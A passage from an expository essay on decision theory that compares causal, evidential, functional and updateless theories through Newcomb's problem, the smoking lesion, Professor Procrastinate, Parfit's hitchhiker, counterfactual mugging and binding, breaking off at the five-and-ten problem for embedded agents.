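where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K. The student might give 60% to "I would pass only if I studied", 30% to "I would pass either way" and 10% to "I would fail either way". Studying then comes to 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8, as before, and not studying to 3. His lazy argument fails because studying is better under the hypothesis he thinks most likely.

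In Newcomb's problem the agent can no longer affect what is in the opaque box, so "full" and "empty" can serve as the hypotheses. Let q be her credence that the box is full. The expected value of one-boxing is 1,000,000q, and that of two-boxing is 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which simplifies to 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing's expected value is higher by exactly 1,000, whatever q is and whatever was predicted.

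Two-boxers have another argument, which Kment traces to Nozick. If the agent could look inside the opaque box, she would want to take both boxes whether she found it full or empty. She already knows this, so it seems odd for her to take the extra $1,000 only if she can look first. One-boxers reply that people who reason this way nearly always find the opaque box empty, though philosophers disagree about whether one-boxers' ending up richer shows that their choice is more rational.

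### Supposing a different output

CDT treats the prediction as a fixed fact. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that this ignores a real connection between the prediction and the choice. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and are used to add 6288 and 1048, both will display 7336. Neither display causes the other, but they agree because both calculators compute the same function. Likewise, a good enough predictor has an accurate model of the agent's reasoning, so the model and the agent reach the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It excludes coincidence. If both calculators happened to be pink, choosing a green one in place of the first would not have changed the colour of the second.

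Functional decision theory (FDT) builds this relation into the supposition. The agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure returned a certain answer, and she lets everything that depends on the answer change with it. Yudkowsky and Soares write this with an operator that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal models. A causal model is a probability distribution together with a graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects. The operation do(X = x) sets a variable X to the value x, updates whatever lies downstream of X in the graph, and leaves everything else alone. In this notation a CDT agent calculates with do(Act = a). The prediction is not downstream of her act, so it stays put. An FDT agent calculates with

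FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(s | do(F = a)) · U(a, s)

where F is the output of her own decision procedure, given her model of the world and her observations. Her graph has arrows from F both to her act and to the prediction. Setting F to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 99% likely to be empty. One-boxing comes to 990,000 and two-boxing to 11,000, the same figures as for EDT.

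She doesn't have to believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. One might object that once she has worked out that she will take one box, she can be almost certain that the million is there, so she should take the other $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her procedure returning a different answer, and in that case the predictor would probably not have put the million there.

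They reply similarly to the objection that two-boxing dominates one-boxing. Holding the prediction fixed while varying the act, they say, is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Every way of supposing an act has its own version of dominance, so the dominance argument for two-boxing only restates CDT. This seems right as a point about logic, but it doesn't show that FDT's version is better, and a causal decision theorist can fairly say that people normally hold the past fixed when they wonder whether to do something.

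### The smoking lesion

Newcomb's problem alone gives FDT no advantage over EDT, so FDT's defenders rely on a second case, the smoking lesion, in which smoking does not cause cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance. An agent who doesn't know whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. She values smoking at 1,000 and not dying of cancer at 1,000,000.

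Suppose she thinks that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. She would be 99% confident of surviving if she learned that she was going to refrain, and 99% confident of dying if she learned that she was going to smoke. The probabilities and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so EDT gives 990,000 for refraining and 11,000 for smoking. Her chance r of surviving is the same either way under CDT, so smoking is ahead by 1,000.

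FDT agrees with CDT here. A lesion doesn't contain a model of anyone's reasoning, and whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on what her decision procedure returns. There is no arrow from F to the lesion, so she smokes.

| | Newcomb: one box | Newcomb: both boxes | Lesion: refrain | Lesion: smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 990,000 | 11,000 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| CDT | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 1,000 | 1,000,000r | 1,000,000r + 1,000 |
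| FDT | 990,000 | 11,000 | 1,000,000r | 1,000,000r + 1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a thought experiment about contracts. Before the predictor makes its forecast, a CDT agent would sign a binding contract to take one box, because signing would cause the box to be full. She would refuse a contract never to smoke, because signing it would do nothing for her health. So even a causal decision theorist would treat the two problems differently, at least before the forecast.

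### The tickle reply

Defenders of EDT usually deny that it recommends refraining. They ask how the lesion makes people smoke, and the most plausible answer is that it gives them a craving, or "tickle", which they can feel. An agent who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion. Let t be the probability that someone with her craving has the lesion. Her chance of survival is then 0.01t + 0.99(1 − t) whether or not she smokes, since smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. EDT therefore ranks smoking above refraining by 1,000, without relying on any claims about causes.

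*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book-length defence of EDT, points out that the reply assumes both that the lesion works through the agent's desires and that she knows what those desires are. Bas van Fraassen questioned the first assumption by imagining a gene that affects whether someone who intends to smoke does so. Ahmed answers that the agent's real option is then only to *try* to smoke, and trying is no evidence of the gene. The commentary accepts this answer but rejects the second assumption, because decision theory requires an agent to maximise expected utility by her actual beliefs and desires, which she could do without being able to report them.

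The commentary also offers a version of the case in which the tickle doesn't help. The agent believes that a certain gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so overwhelming that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. All carriers smoke, and it is rational for them to do so. The agent doesn't have the gene and has only a mild desire to smoke, but she can't tell by introspection how strong her desire is. If she refrains, she can be confident that she isn't a carrier, so she should refrain according to EDT but smoke according to CDT. It is hard to be sure that this case is coherent, as the commentary also notes, because it would be odd for someone to be unable to tell an overwhelming desire from a mild one.

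Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey tried to generalize the reply. They argued that a lesion, or whatever a predictor is tracking, can affect a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she has finished deliberating and knows what those are (this knowledge is the "metatickle"), her act provides no further evidence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, complains that Eells and Jeffrey hardly explain how deliberation works. Brian Skyrms had shown that evidential and causal decision theory don't reliably converge even if Eells and Jeffrey's assumptions are granted. Huttegger drops one of those assumptions and builds models in which the two theories do converge, except when the agent expects to carry out her choices imperfectly.

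Anyone who likes EDT because it recommends one-boxing should be wary of the metatickle defence. If the metatickle stops smoking from being evidence of the lesion, it also stops one-boxing from being evidence of what was predicted, and EDT then recommends taking both boxes. For EDT to recommend both smoking and one-boxing, its defender has to claim that the agent can feel the lesion's effect on her but can't detect whatever the predictor relies on.

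Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the smoking lesion is a bad example and recommend dropping it. In their formal version, the agent has one of two possible sets of preferences and doesn't know which, and they agree with Eells that this is contrived. They also note that if everyone in the population followed EDT and refrained from smoking, there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion for her to worry about.

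The replacement example is a blackmail letter. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to her only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is conclusive evidence that the house has no termites, so under EDT paying is worth −1,000 and refusing −1,000,000, and she pays. Introspection doesn't change this, because her act remains evidence about the termites however well she knows her own desires. Under both CDT and FDT she should refuse, since nothing she does about the letter will affect the termites. A committed evidentialist can still reply that, among people who get such letters, the ones who pay have no termites, but this position is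 much less comfortable than using the tickle defence to justify smoking.

### Is the missing item an input?

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion show that credences over states and acts, utilities and options are not enough to determine which act is rational. As Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed in 1978, renaming the states and acts turns one problem into the other, with the same probabilities and payoffs. A function given only this information would have to treat the two problems alike. FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking, which do not match under the renaming, so it must use other information. CDT gives matching answers, but it too needs information that the probabilities leave out. A correlation between smoking and cancer is consistent with smoking causing cancer and with a gene causing both, and CDT gives different advice in the two cases.

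One way to repair f is to add the missing information to the agent's beliefs. Instead of a probability distribution P alone, the input would be a pair (P, G), where G is a graph of what depends on what. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that using causal models for FDT amounts to adding such a graph to the definition of a decision situation. James Joyce's representation theorem gives some support to this approach. Savage's theorem and Bolker's theorem for Jeffrey's theory each supported a particular formula, while Joyce's covers both EDT and CDT, depending on how one interprets its probabilities. Joyce concluded that the two theories agree about how to value prospects but disagree about the right "epistemic perspective" from which to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that his theorem covers FDT as well.

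Huttegger instead describes EDT and Lewis's CDT as different functions that can take the same input. Both can start from exactly the same beliefs, including beliefs about causes and about how strongly one's acts are evidence for states. An evidentialist in Newcomb's problem knows that her choice doesn't cause the money to be there. She differs from the causal decision theorist only in how she evaluates acts.

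Let S be a rule that takes an act and returns the probabilities the agent should use when supposing it. One can write a single function f(P, U, A, S), or fix S in advance and get a different function of P, U and A for each choice of S. The choice makes little formal difference, but it affects how we see the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers. If S is an input that each agent supplies, like U, then both are instrumentally rational given their own S and have nothing to argue about. Nearly everyone in the debate thinks instead that one way of supposing an act is correct for everybody. If they are right, Huttegger's description is more accurate. The extra beliefs about causes or logical dependence belong in the input, and the decision to use them belongs to the function.

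Kment's own theory shows how far one could go towards a single function. It responds to a case of Ahmed's in which someone who is certain of determinism must either raise her arm or keep it down. She is in effect betting on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, made it inevitable that she would keep it down:

| | Inevitable | Not inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
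| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

Under standard CDT, she should raise it, because raising it pays $9 more in each column. But she is sure to lose $1 if she raises it, since keeping it down was then not inevitable, and sure to win $1 if she keeps it down. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep it down. Kment proposes that an agent evaluate her options as EDT does on the assumption that facts outside her influence determine her action, and as CDT does on the assumption that they don't. She then averages the two assessments, with weights that reflect her beliefs about whether her action is determined in this way. Everyone follows the same rule, and whether it agrees with EDT or CDT depends on the agent's beliefs about determinism rather than on a choice between theories. To defend this rule, Kment has to restrict the dominance principle that two-boxers rely on.

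EDT needs the fewest inputs, but it still needs more than the P in the original formula, which covered only states of the world. Savage assigned no probabilities to acts. To calculate P(s | a), an agent needs credences about what she will do. If she is certain that she won't do a, then P(a) = 0, so calculating P(s | a) would mean dividing by zero, and the option's value is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that she then ignores the option, so an agent who is certain that she will take a $1 bill rather than a $100 bill would take the $1.

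Allowing for a little doubt doesn't always fix this. Suppose she thinks she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had hit her brain, in which case she would need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Taking the $100 would then be evidence that she needs the check-up, so she takes the $1, and her strange belief turns out to be accurate. One could rule out such a belief as unreasonable, but that means restricting which credences EDT can take as inputs.

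Counterfactuals can also enter through the utilities. Someone might care about what she would have got had she chosen differently, as people who feel regret do. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) provides axioms for such preferences and shows that they can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, provided that outcomes include what would have happened under the other options. It also cites work by Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont that represents an agent's preferences over interventions by a causal model and a utility function. These results strengthen the case for including causal and counterfactual information in the input, but they leave open whether an agent should respond to it as a causal decision theorist would.

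### Supposing what is mathematically false

If G is part of the input, we need to know what makes G correct. Pearl has explained in detail how to infer the arrows of a causal graph from observation and experiment. FDT needs arrows from the output of a mathematical function to events in the world, and nobody has given a comparable account of those. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

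However, a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's procedure in fact returns "one box", it could no more have returned "both boxes" than 6288 + 1048 could have been 3159. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a *counterpossible*. On Stalnaker's account of conditionals, all counterpossibles are true, because there is no possible world in which the "if" clause holds and the rest fails. So it would be true both that the opaque box would be full if her procedure returned "both boxes" and that it would be empty. Giving each of these conditionals a probability of 1 would value two-boxing at 1,001,000 + 1,000 = 1,002,000, more than any outcome pays.

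Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with a "true" operator, which would update P to represent a scenario in which a given logical sentence holds. They then admit that it isn't clear how to define this operator, and they assume a suitable graph instead. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Benjamin Levinstein and Soares likewise say that a full specification of FDT needs a notion of similarity and logical counterfactuals that are not trivially true.

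Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some conjecture were false. But those mathematicians usually don't know whether the conjecture is true, so ordinary uncertainty may be enough to explain their reasoning. The FDT agent still has to reason about her procedure returning "both boxes" when she is nearly certain that it returns "one box".

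Kocurek argues that most people can avoid the problem. "My decision procedure" might mean either the particular function an agent actually runs or whichever function she would be running in the situation she is imagining. On the second reading, "if my decision procedure returned 'both boxes'" describes a possible situation in which she runs a different procedure. According to Kocurek, this reading is enough to recommend one-boxing and smoking. It suits human beings, who don't know exactly what procedure they run, but not an agent that is certain of its own procedure and would remain certain under the supposition. An artificial agent that can read its source code might be such an agent, and FDT's designers had artificial agents in mind from the start.

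The second reading may also lose some of what Yudkowsky and Soares wanted. They imagine two species that develop the same decision theory independently, as both might discover arithmetic. If a member of one species had run a different procedure, we have no reason to think the other species would have too. On Kocurek's reading, she could then infer nothing about their choice from her own, although on the original theory both choices depend on the same function.

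Kocurek lists several accounts of counterpossibles for agents who can't avoid them. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones, and others allow mathematical facts as nodes in a causal model. Wolfgang Schwarz worries that supposing a contradiction would break the laws of probability, since a sentence and its negation might both get probability 1. Kocurek replies that an agent who entertains an impossibility can be using words such as "not" in a non-standard sense, while the theorist describing her credences uses the standard one. To evaluate a counterpossible, the agent looks for reinterpretations of her terms that make the "if" clause true and checks whether the rest is true too. But a great many reinterpretations are possible, and Kocurek concedes that which ones are reasonable depends on context.

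Logicians are still working on the subject, as *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) shows, and decision theorists on internet forums have tried more directly to build what FDT needs. *Operationalizing FDT* begins with an ambiguity in the do-operator. In an ordinary causal model an agent can't have observed anything downstream of an act she hasn't yet performed, but in a logical graph she can, because she might already have seen what the predictor put in the box. If she keeps that observation while supposing a different output, the supposition has no effect on the box, so the post's preferred operator first "forgets" everything downstream of the output.

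The post then proposes inferring the arrows from which logical facts are independent of which others, given the rest, much as statisticians do with ordinary data. This works only for facts whose truth the agent doesn't yet know, so she needs a way to return to a state of ignorance. Another suggestion is to count two facts as connected if their shortest proofs share structure. One commenter objected that this could detect facts that support each other but not facts that count against each other. The recommended procedure starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, and the post says that a proper formalisation would have to eliminate that step.

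*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a decision procedure that doesn't use counterpossibles. The agent starts with the option that CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that match her own decision-making, such as a simulation of her, and tests each match with the ordinary methods for checking whether two programs do the same thing. She chooses as though she were setting the output of both her own decision-making and the matching process if she would do better that way, allowing for the chance that the match is spurious. She one-boxes against a predictor who simulates her and two-boxes against one who only checks her genes.

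This is probably the most usable version of FDT so far, but its answer depends on the agent's skill at finding matches. According to the post, agents with different abilities will legitimately decide differently. Two people with the same credences, utilities and options could face the same predictor, and one would take one box while the other took both, because only the first had found a way to check that the predictor was running a copy of her.

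## Available actions: acts, plans and policies

When the walker remembered her raincoat, the best thing for her to do changed, although her credences and utilities stayed the same. The function f picks the best member of the set of options A, so we have to specify what A contains. Philosophers have written much less about this than about probabilities and utilities, and *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, still describes work on it as scarce.

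The set of available actions, A, must exclude anything the agent cannot bring about. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that the expected utility formula can rank any proposition, including the proposition that somebody found a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That proposition has very high expected utility, but nobody ought to bring it about now, because nobody can. It is harder to decide whether A should include actions that the agent could perform but won't.

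### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example comes from Holly Smith. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees and then writes nothing, the student will get no job. She is able to write the comments, but if she agreed, she would put them off and never write them. Let the three outcomes be worth 10, 5 and 0.

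According to *actualism*, the value of an option depends on what would in fact happen if the agent took it. Agreeing would lead to 0 and declining to 5, so she should decline. According to *possibilism*, she should do whatever is part of the best course of action she could follow over the rest of her life, so she should agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that the two sides can agree about everything she is able to do but disagree about which of those things count as relevant options.

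Most of this debate concerns moral obligation, but the same question arises about self-interest. Christopher Woodard imagines a nervous flyer, Smith, who would do best to buy a plane ticket and board the plane. But if she bought the ticket, she would stay at home and waste the money. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy it.

The main objection to possibilism is that it can require the first step towards the worst outcome. A friend who knew Procrastinate well would advise her to decline. Fred Feldman replies that good advice need not be true. If a child always does the opposite of what we tell him, and many lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. This reply works for advice to other people, but it helps less when Procrastinate advises herself, since she would have to believe her own false advice.

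Actualism, by contrast, lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one today. This is a serious objection to a theory of moral obligation, but it matters less for f, which is only meant to find the best choice at one moment given the agent's beliefs, including those about her own later conduct. If Procrastinate's credence that she would write the comments is p, agreeing is worth 10p and declining is worth 5, so she should agree only if p is more than a half.

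Some philosophers accept both answers. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter make obligations relative to a set of options. Procrastinate ought to decline if the options are "agree" and "decline", but she ought to agree and write if they are "agree and write", "agree and don't write" and "decline". Travis Timmerman defends a hybrid view with a separate practical "ought" that takes the agent's shortcomings into account. Neither view specifies which set to put into f, so the same woman with the same beliefs and desires gets different advice depending on how finely we describe her options.

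### Options as decisions

Hedden holds that an agent's options are all and only the decisions she can make right now. He argues for this with the example of a hiker, Jane, who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to ford it but has serious doubts about whether she can. Suppose getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back 4 and being swept away −100, and she puts her chance of getting across at 80%. If "ford the creek" is an option, its expected utility is 10, because supposing that she fords the creek excludes the possibility that she is swept away. If the option is instead "*decide* to ford the creek", its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12, and she should turn back.

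Hedden asks for a theory of options that meets three conditions:

1. The agent is able to do whatever counts as an option for her.
2. She believes that she is able to do it.
3. Anyone with the same beliefs and desires has the same options.

The last condition rules out defining an agent's options as everything she correctly believes she can do. Jane might be confident that she can ford a creek, and a twin with exactly the same beliefs and desires might face a slightly deeper creek that she can't ford. If fording were an option only for Jane, neither could tell what she ought to do. But both can decide to ford, and Hedden argues that only decisions meet all three conditions.

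The proposal also counts the consequences of deciding. In another of Hedden's examples, someone would like to skip church but believes that God punishes people who decide to skip it and forgives people who oversleep. Suppose a morning at home is worth 10, church 5 and the punishment −20, and she thinks that if she stays at home, there is an 80% chance that she will have overslept. The expected value of staying at home is then 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, which is higher than the value of church. The expected value of deciding to stay at home is 10 − 20 = −10. She should use the second figure because she can't decide to oversleep by accident.

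Procrastinate's options are to decide to agree, to decide to decline, and so on. On Michael Bratman's account of decisions, she can't decide to do something if she believes the decision would be ineffective, so "decide to agree and write" isn't available to her. Even if it were, its expected utility would be low. She should decide to decline, and there is no second set of options to produce a conflicting answer. Hedden adds that she may still deserve criticism for weakness of will, or for an unfounded belief that she is weak-willed.

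If only present decisions are options, then a sequence of trades is never an option, and Hedden concludes that money pumps don't show anyone to be irrational. Anyone who accepts Hedden's account of A therefore needs another argument for the expected utility axioms that constrain U, such as Transitivity.

Koon (2020) argues in *Options Must Be External* that not even decisions satisfy Hedden's conditions. Harry Frankfurt had imagined a demon who watches someone's brain and steps in if she is about to make a certain decision. Hedden replied that the demands of rationality don't apply to such a person. Koon describes someone who can invest his savings, buy a dozen lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop him from deciding to jump but would leave the other two decisions to him. Buying the tickets would still be foolish, so rationality does apply to him, but his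 options depend on the angel, who is not part of his mind.

Koon then argues that any agent could have a duplicate, in exactly the same mental state, whom a bus is about to kill before he can complete any decision. The first condition implies that the duplicate has no options, and the third implies that the agent has no options that the duplicate lacks, so nobody ever has any options. Koon keeps the first condition, drops the third and defines options in terms of bodily movements instead.

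This argument shows that the two conditions can't both hold without exception. But Hedden wanted the third condition because an agent should *typically* be able to tell what she ought to do, and cases like the unseen bus are rare. He could claim instead that people know more reliably which decisions they can make than which creeks they can ford. That seems true, but it makes the superiority of decisions a matter of degree.

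It can also be hard to describe options at the right level of detail. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, discusses Richard Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and in effect chooses between thousands of slightly different postures. "Decide to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish between these postures. "Decide to hold the joints at such-and-such angles" does, but the marksman has no idea which of these decisions he is making. If it were one of his options, he would be irrational not to claim a prize offered for choosing exactly those angles. Schwarz suggests that a model of an agent should include a set of "virtual" options, one for each decision she can make, which don't transparently describe anything. This suits a theorist modelling a marksman or a robot, but doesn't help a person who wants to write down her own A.

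### Plans and policies

An agent who expects to make more than one choice can also compare whole plans, which may give a different answer from comparing acts. In an example from Schwarz, an agent chooses between two doors. Behind the left door is a transparent box containing $7. Behind the right door are two opaque boxes, one black and one white, and anyone who goes in has to take one of them. A psychologist has worked out which box the agent would take if she went in, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other.

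Suppose the agent has no idea which box she would take. Under CDT, the plan "go right and take the black box" is worth $5, because there is an even chance that the $10 is in the black box. The same goes for the white box, so the best plan is to go left for $7. But if she considers only what would happen if she went right, she would take one of the boxes and almost certainly find $10 in it. Schwarz concludes that she shouldn't follow the best plan, even if she is sure that she will.

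In that case she learns nothing between her choices. When an agent does learn something, she can choose a policy, a rule that specifies in advance what to do after each possible observation. The usual example is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves the box empty. The small box contains $1,000 as before, and the forecast is right 99% of the time.

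Suppose she looks and sees the million. Taking both boxes now gets her $1,001,000, and taking one gets her $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agree that she should take both, because her choice can't affect what is in the box and is no longer evidence about it either. Before she looks, however, she can compare four policies:

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 990,010 |
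| Take one | Take one | 990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 10,010 |

The first figure is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000. The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million, although that act yields $1,000 less than taking it.

Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of decision theory, says in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that the case is very confusing for people who think only about acts. It can seem ill-defined to them because the predictor is responding to what the agent *would* do if she saw a full box. Schwarz found that many of his students who favoured one-boxing in the ordinary problem also favoured it here. They thought that committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there, a reason that had nothing to do with evidence.

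Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem has the same structure in a more natural setting. A driver finds someone dying in the desert with no money on her. He will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once they arrive, and he has no way to make her pay. At the cash machine, she is already safe and paying only costs her 1,000, so under both CDT and EDT she should walk away. If her life is worth 1,000,000 and the driver's predictions are 99% accurate, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010, compared with 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 for the policy of walking away.

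If Bratman is right about decisions and she expects to leave without paying, then she can't escape by deciding in the desert to pay on arrival, because that decision isn't one of her options.

### Counterfactual mugging and updateless choice

In the transparent-box and hitchhiker problems, what the agent observes depends on her policy. When an FDT agent considers a different policy, she can treat the contents of the box as changing with it. In *counterfactual mugging*, she observes the result of a fair coin toss, which doesn't depend on her policy. A reliable and honest predictor tosses the coin. If it lands heads, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have given him $100 had it landed tails. If it lands tails, he asks her for $100. The agent has to decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

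| | Before the toss | After seeing tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 | −100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Nothing about the agent affects the coin. If she knows it landed tails and supposes she has a different policy, the coin is still tails, and paying still loses $100. Evaluating policies is therefore not enough to make her pay, because she must also use the credences she had before she saw the coin.

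This is *updateless* choice, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009 as updateless decision theory. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under her earlier credences, then does what it prescribes for the observation she has made. She knows that the coin landed tails, but she uses this only to find what her policy prescribes, not to decide which policy is best. According to the exchange, an agent who follows Yudkowsky's older timeless decision theory refuses to pay the mugger, and he and Soares meant FDT to be updateless.

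The obvious objection is that she is knowingly giving away $100 for nothing. An updateless agent can answer that anyone who refuses also gives up $10,000 half the time. The objector will say that this isn't one of those times. Neither can persuade the other by repeating the calculation, since they agree about both columns of the table.

Demski points out that an updateless agent needs a set of earlier credences, and it is unclear how much of what she knows she should set aside. If the mugger had used the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, it is unclear whether she should reason from a time when she hadn't calculated the digit, even though no other value was ever possible. Demski also doubts that realistic agents have a prior in the required sense, rather than a series of more or less coherent states of belief.

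### Binding

A less controversial way to get the benefits of a good policy is to make sure that one will follow it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) call this binding in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. As Schwarz explains, an agent who binds herself to take one box turns her future self into an automaton that no longer makes a choice when the time comes. Under CDT, the hitchhiker should sign an enforceable contract in the desert if she can, just as a CDT agent would sign one before the forecast in Newcomb's problem.

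Binding changes the set of options A but not the function f. It adds the option "sign" in the desert, and an agent who has signed can only "pay" at the cash machine. An updateless agent still has both options at the cash machine and chooses to pay.

Arntzenius and colleagues use binding to defend standard decision theory against puzzles about infinitely many choices. In one, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time. More apple is always better, but if she eats infinitely many slices, she will be expelled from the Garden. Whatever she does about the other slices, one more can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she should accept each slice. She accepts them all and is expelled. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares her to someone with intransitive preferences, since a money pump can exploit her too, although her preferences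 have no obvious defect.

If Eve could bind herself to stop after a thousand slices, she would avoid expulsion. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that when a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the rule. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) replies that this claim has surprising implications for other debates and should be rejected.

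If the claim is right, CDT isn't to blame when the hitchhiker is left in the desert, which many causal decision theorists would welcome. But the agent with cyclic preferences then seems blameless too, since she could have avoided the money pump by binding herself to trade once and stop. So a causal decision theorist who appeals to binding to defend CDT in the hitchhiker case shouldn't also use money pumps to defend Transitivity.

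### Do the theories have different types?

Some writers on LessWrong conclude that theories which choose policies and theories which choose acts can't be rivals, because they are different types of function. Let P₀ stand for an agent's credences before she observes anything and Π for the set of her policies. The two kinds of theory then look like this:

Act theory: (P, U, A) → an act

Policy theory: (P₀, U, Π) → a policy

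It would be a mistake to criticise one for not serving the other's purpose.

The difference in type is real but easy to remove. A policy is a function from observations to acts, so applying it to the agent's actual observation o gives an act. An act theory can likewise start from P₀ and o, update to get P, and return an act. Both theories are then functions from (P₀, o, U, A) to an act, and they can disagree about whether the hitchhiker at the cash machine should pay or walk away. Changing the notation doesn't resolve this disagreement, because she can't do both.

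The type argument does show that f(P, U, A) has too few inputs for an updateless theory, because what an agent should do can depend on her earlier credences as well as her present ones. Suppose the mugger asks two people for $100, and both are now certain that the coin landed tails. One had thought the coin was fair. The other had thought heads had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, so for her the policy of paying was worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90. Under updateless choice, the first should pay and the second should refuse, even if they now agree about everything that bears on the outcome.

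Another version of the argument concerns what an agent is. William MacAskill notes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT and CDT don't evaluate quite the same things, but he doesn't think this affects his objections. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked with Demski, argues in the exchange that FDT's main contribution is the idea that "I am an algorithm" rather than a physical object. He sorts theories by three independent questions: whether the agent is an algorithm or a physical object, whether she evaluates options causally or evidentially, and whether she updates. Demski divides the first question further, since an agent might think of herself as one instance of an algorithm, all its instances, or the policy it implements.

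Critics say that if two theories differ about what the agent is, they are not considering the same decision problem. When a woman plays against an exact copy of herself, CDT treats the copy as somebody else, while on the algorithmic view the copy's choice is also hers. So it proves little that two FDT agents would cooperate with each other and do better. That is a fair complaint about some comparisons of results, but the theories can still be compared, because we can describe the case without deciding who counts as "her". Two bodies run the same program, one of them has to press a button, and the theories recommend different buttons. Sorting the theories as Garrabrant does also makes it easier to see where a disagreement comes from. For instance, agents who update respond differently to the mugger's request than agents who don't, whether or not they think of themselves as algorithms.

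### Decision theory or commitment theory?

A proposal posted online in July 2026 would end the rivalry by giving the two sides different subjects. Decision theory would be about which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" about which choices we should bind ourselves to make. Everyone agrees that it would have been good for the hitchhiker to commit herself in advance. So before any of these situations arises, she should make a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to do. At the cash machine she can then admit that paying is irrational and pay anyway, out of something like loyalty to her past self.

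This is easier to accept than the claim that paying is itself the rational act, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that she can influence the past. But it does require that people can bind themselves just by resolving to. Sometimes they can, and many people get up early because they told themselves to the night before. But Procrastinate doesn't keep his resolutions, and a hitchhiker who knows that she is like him will die in the desert.

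The general commitment also does not quite match updateless choice. A CDT agent who makes it today does so for its effects, which include better treatment from people who predict her behaviour tomorrow. Those effects give her no reason to honour predictions that somebody made last year. A defender can reply that almost nobody has predicted human beings precisely enough for this to matter. That is a good reply in practice, but it concedes that the two theories can recommend different choices. The agent also still faces the hardest questions about updateless choice, because to work out what it *would have been good* to commit to, she needs to know which earlier credences to use and how to suppose a different policy.

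### The five-and-ten problem

So far we have assumed that an agent can work out what would happen if she took each of her options. Demski and Garrabrant study *embedded agents*, which are part of the world they reason about and may be able to reason about themselves. The assumption can fail for such an agent even when the choice is trivial.

A program has to take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its utility is the amount it gets. It has access to its own source code and the rules of the game. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. The program ends up taking the $5, even though this design looks sensible.

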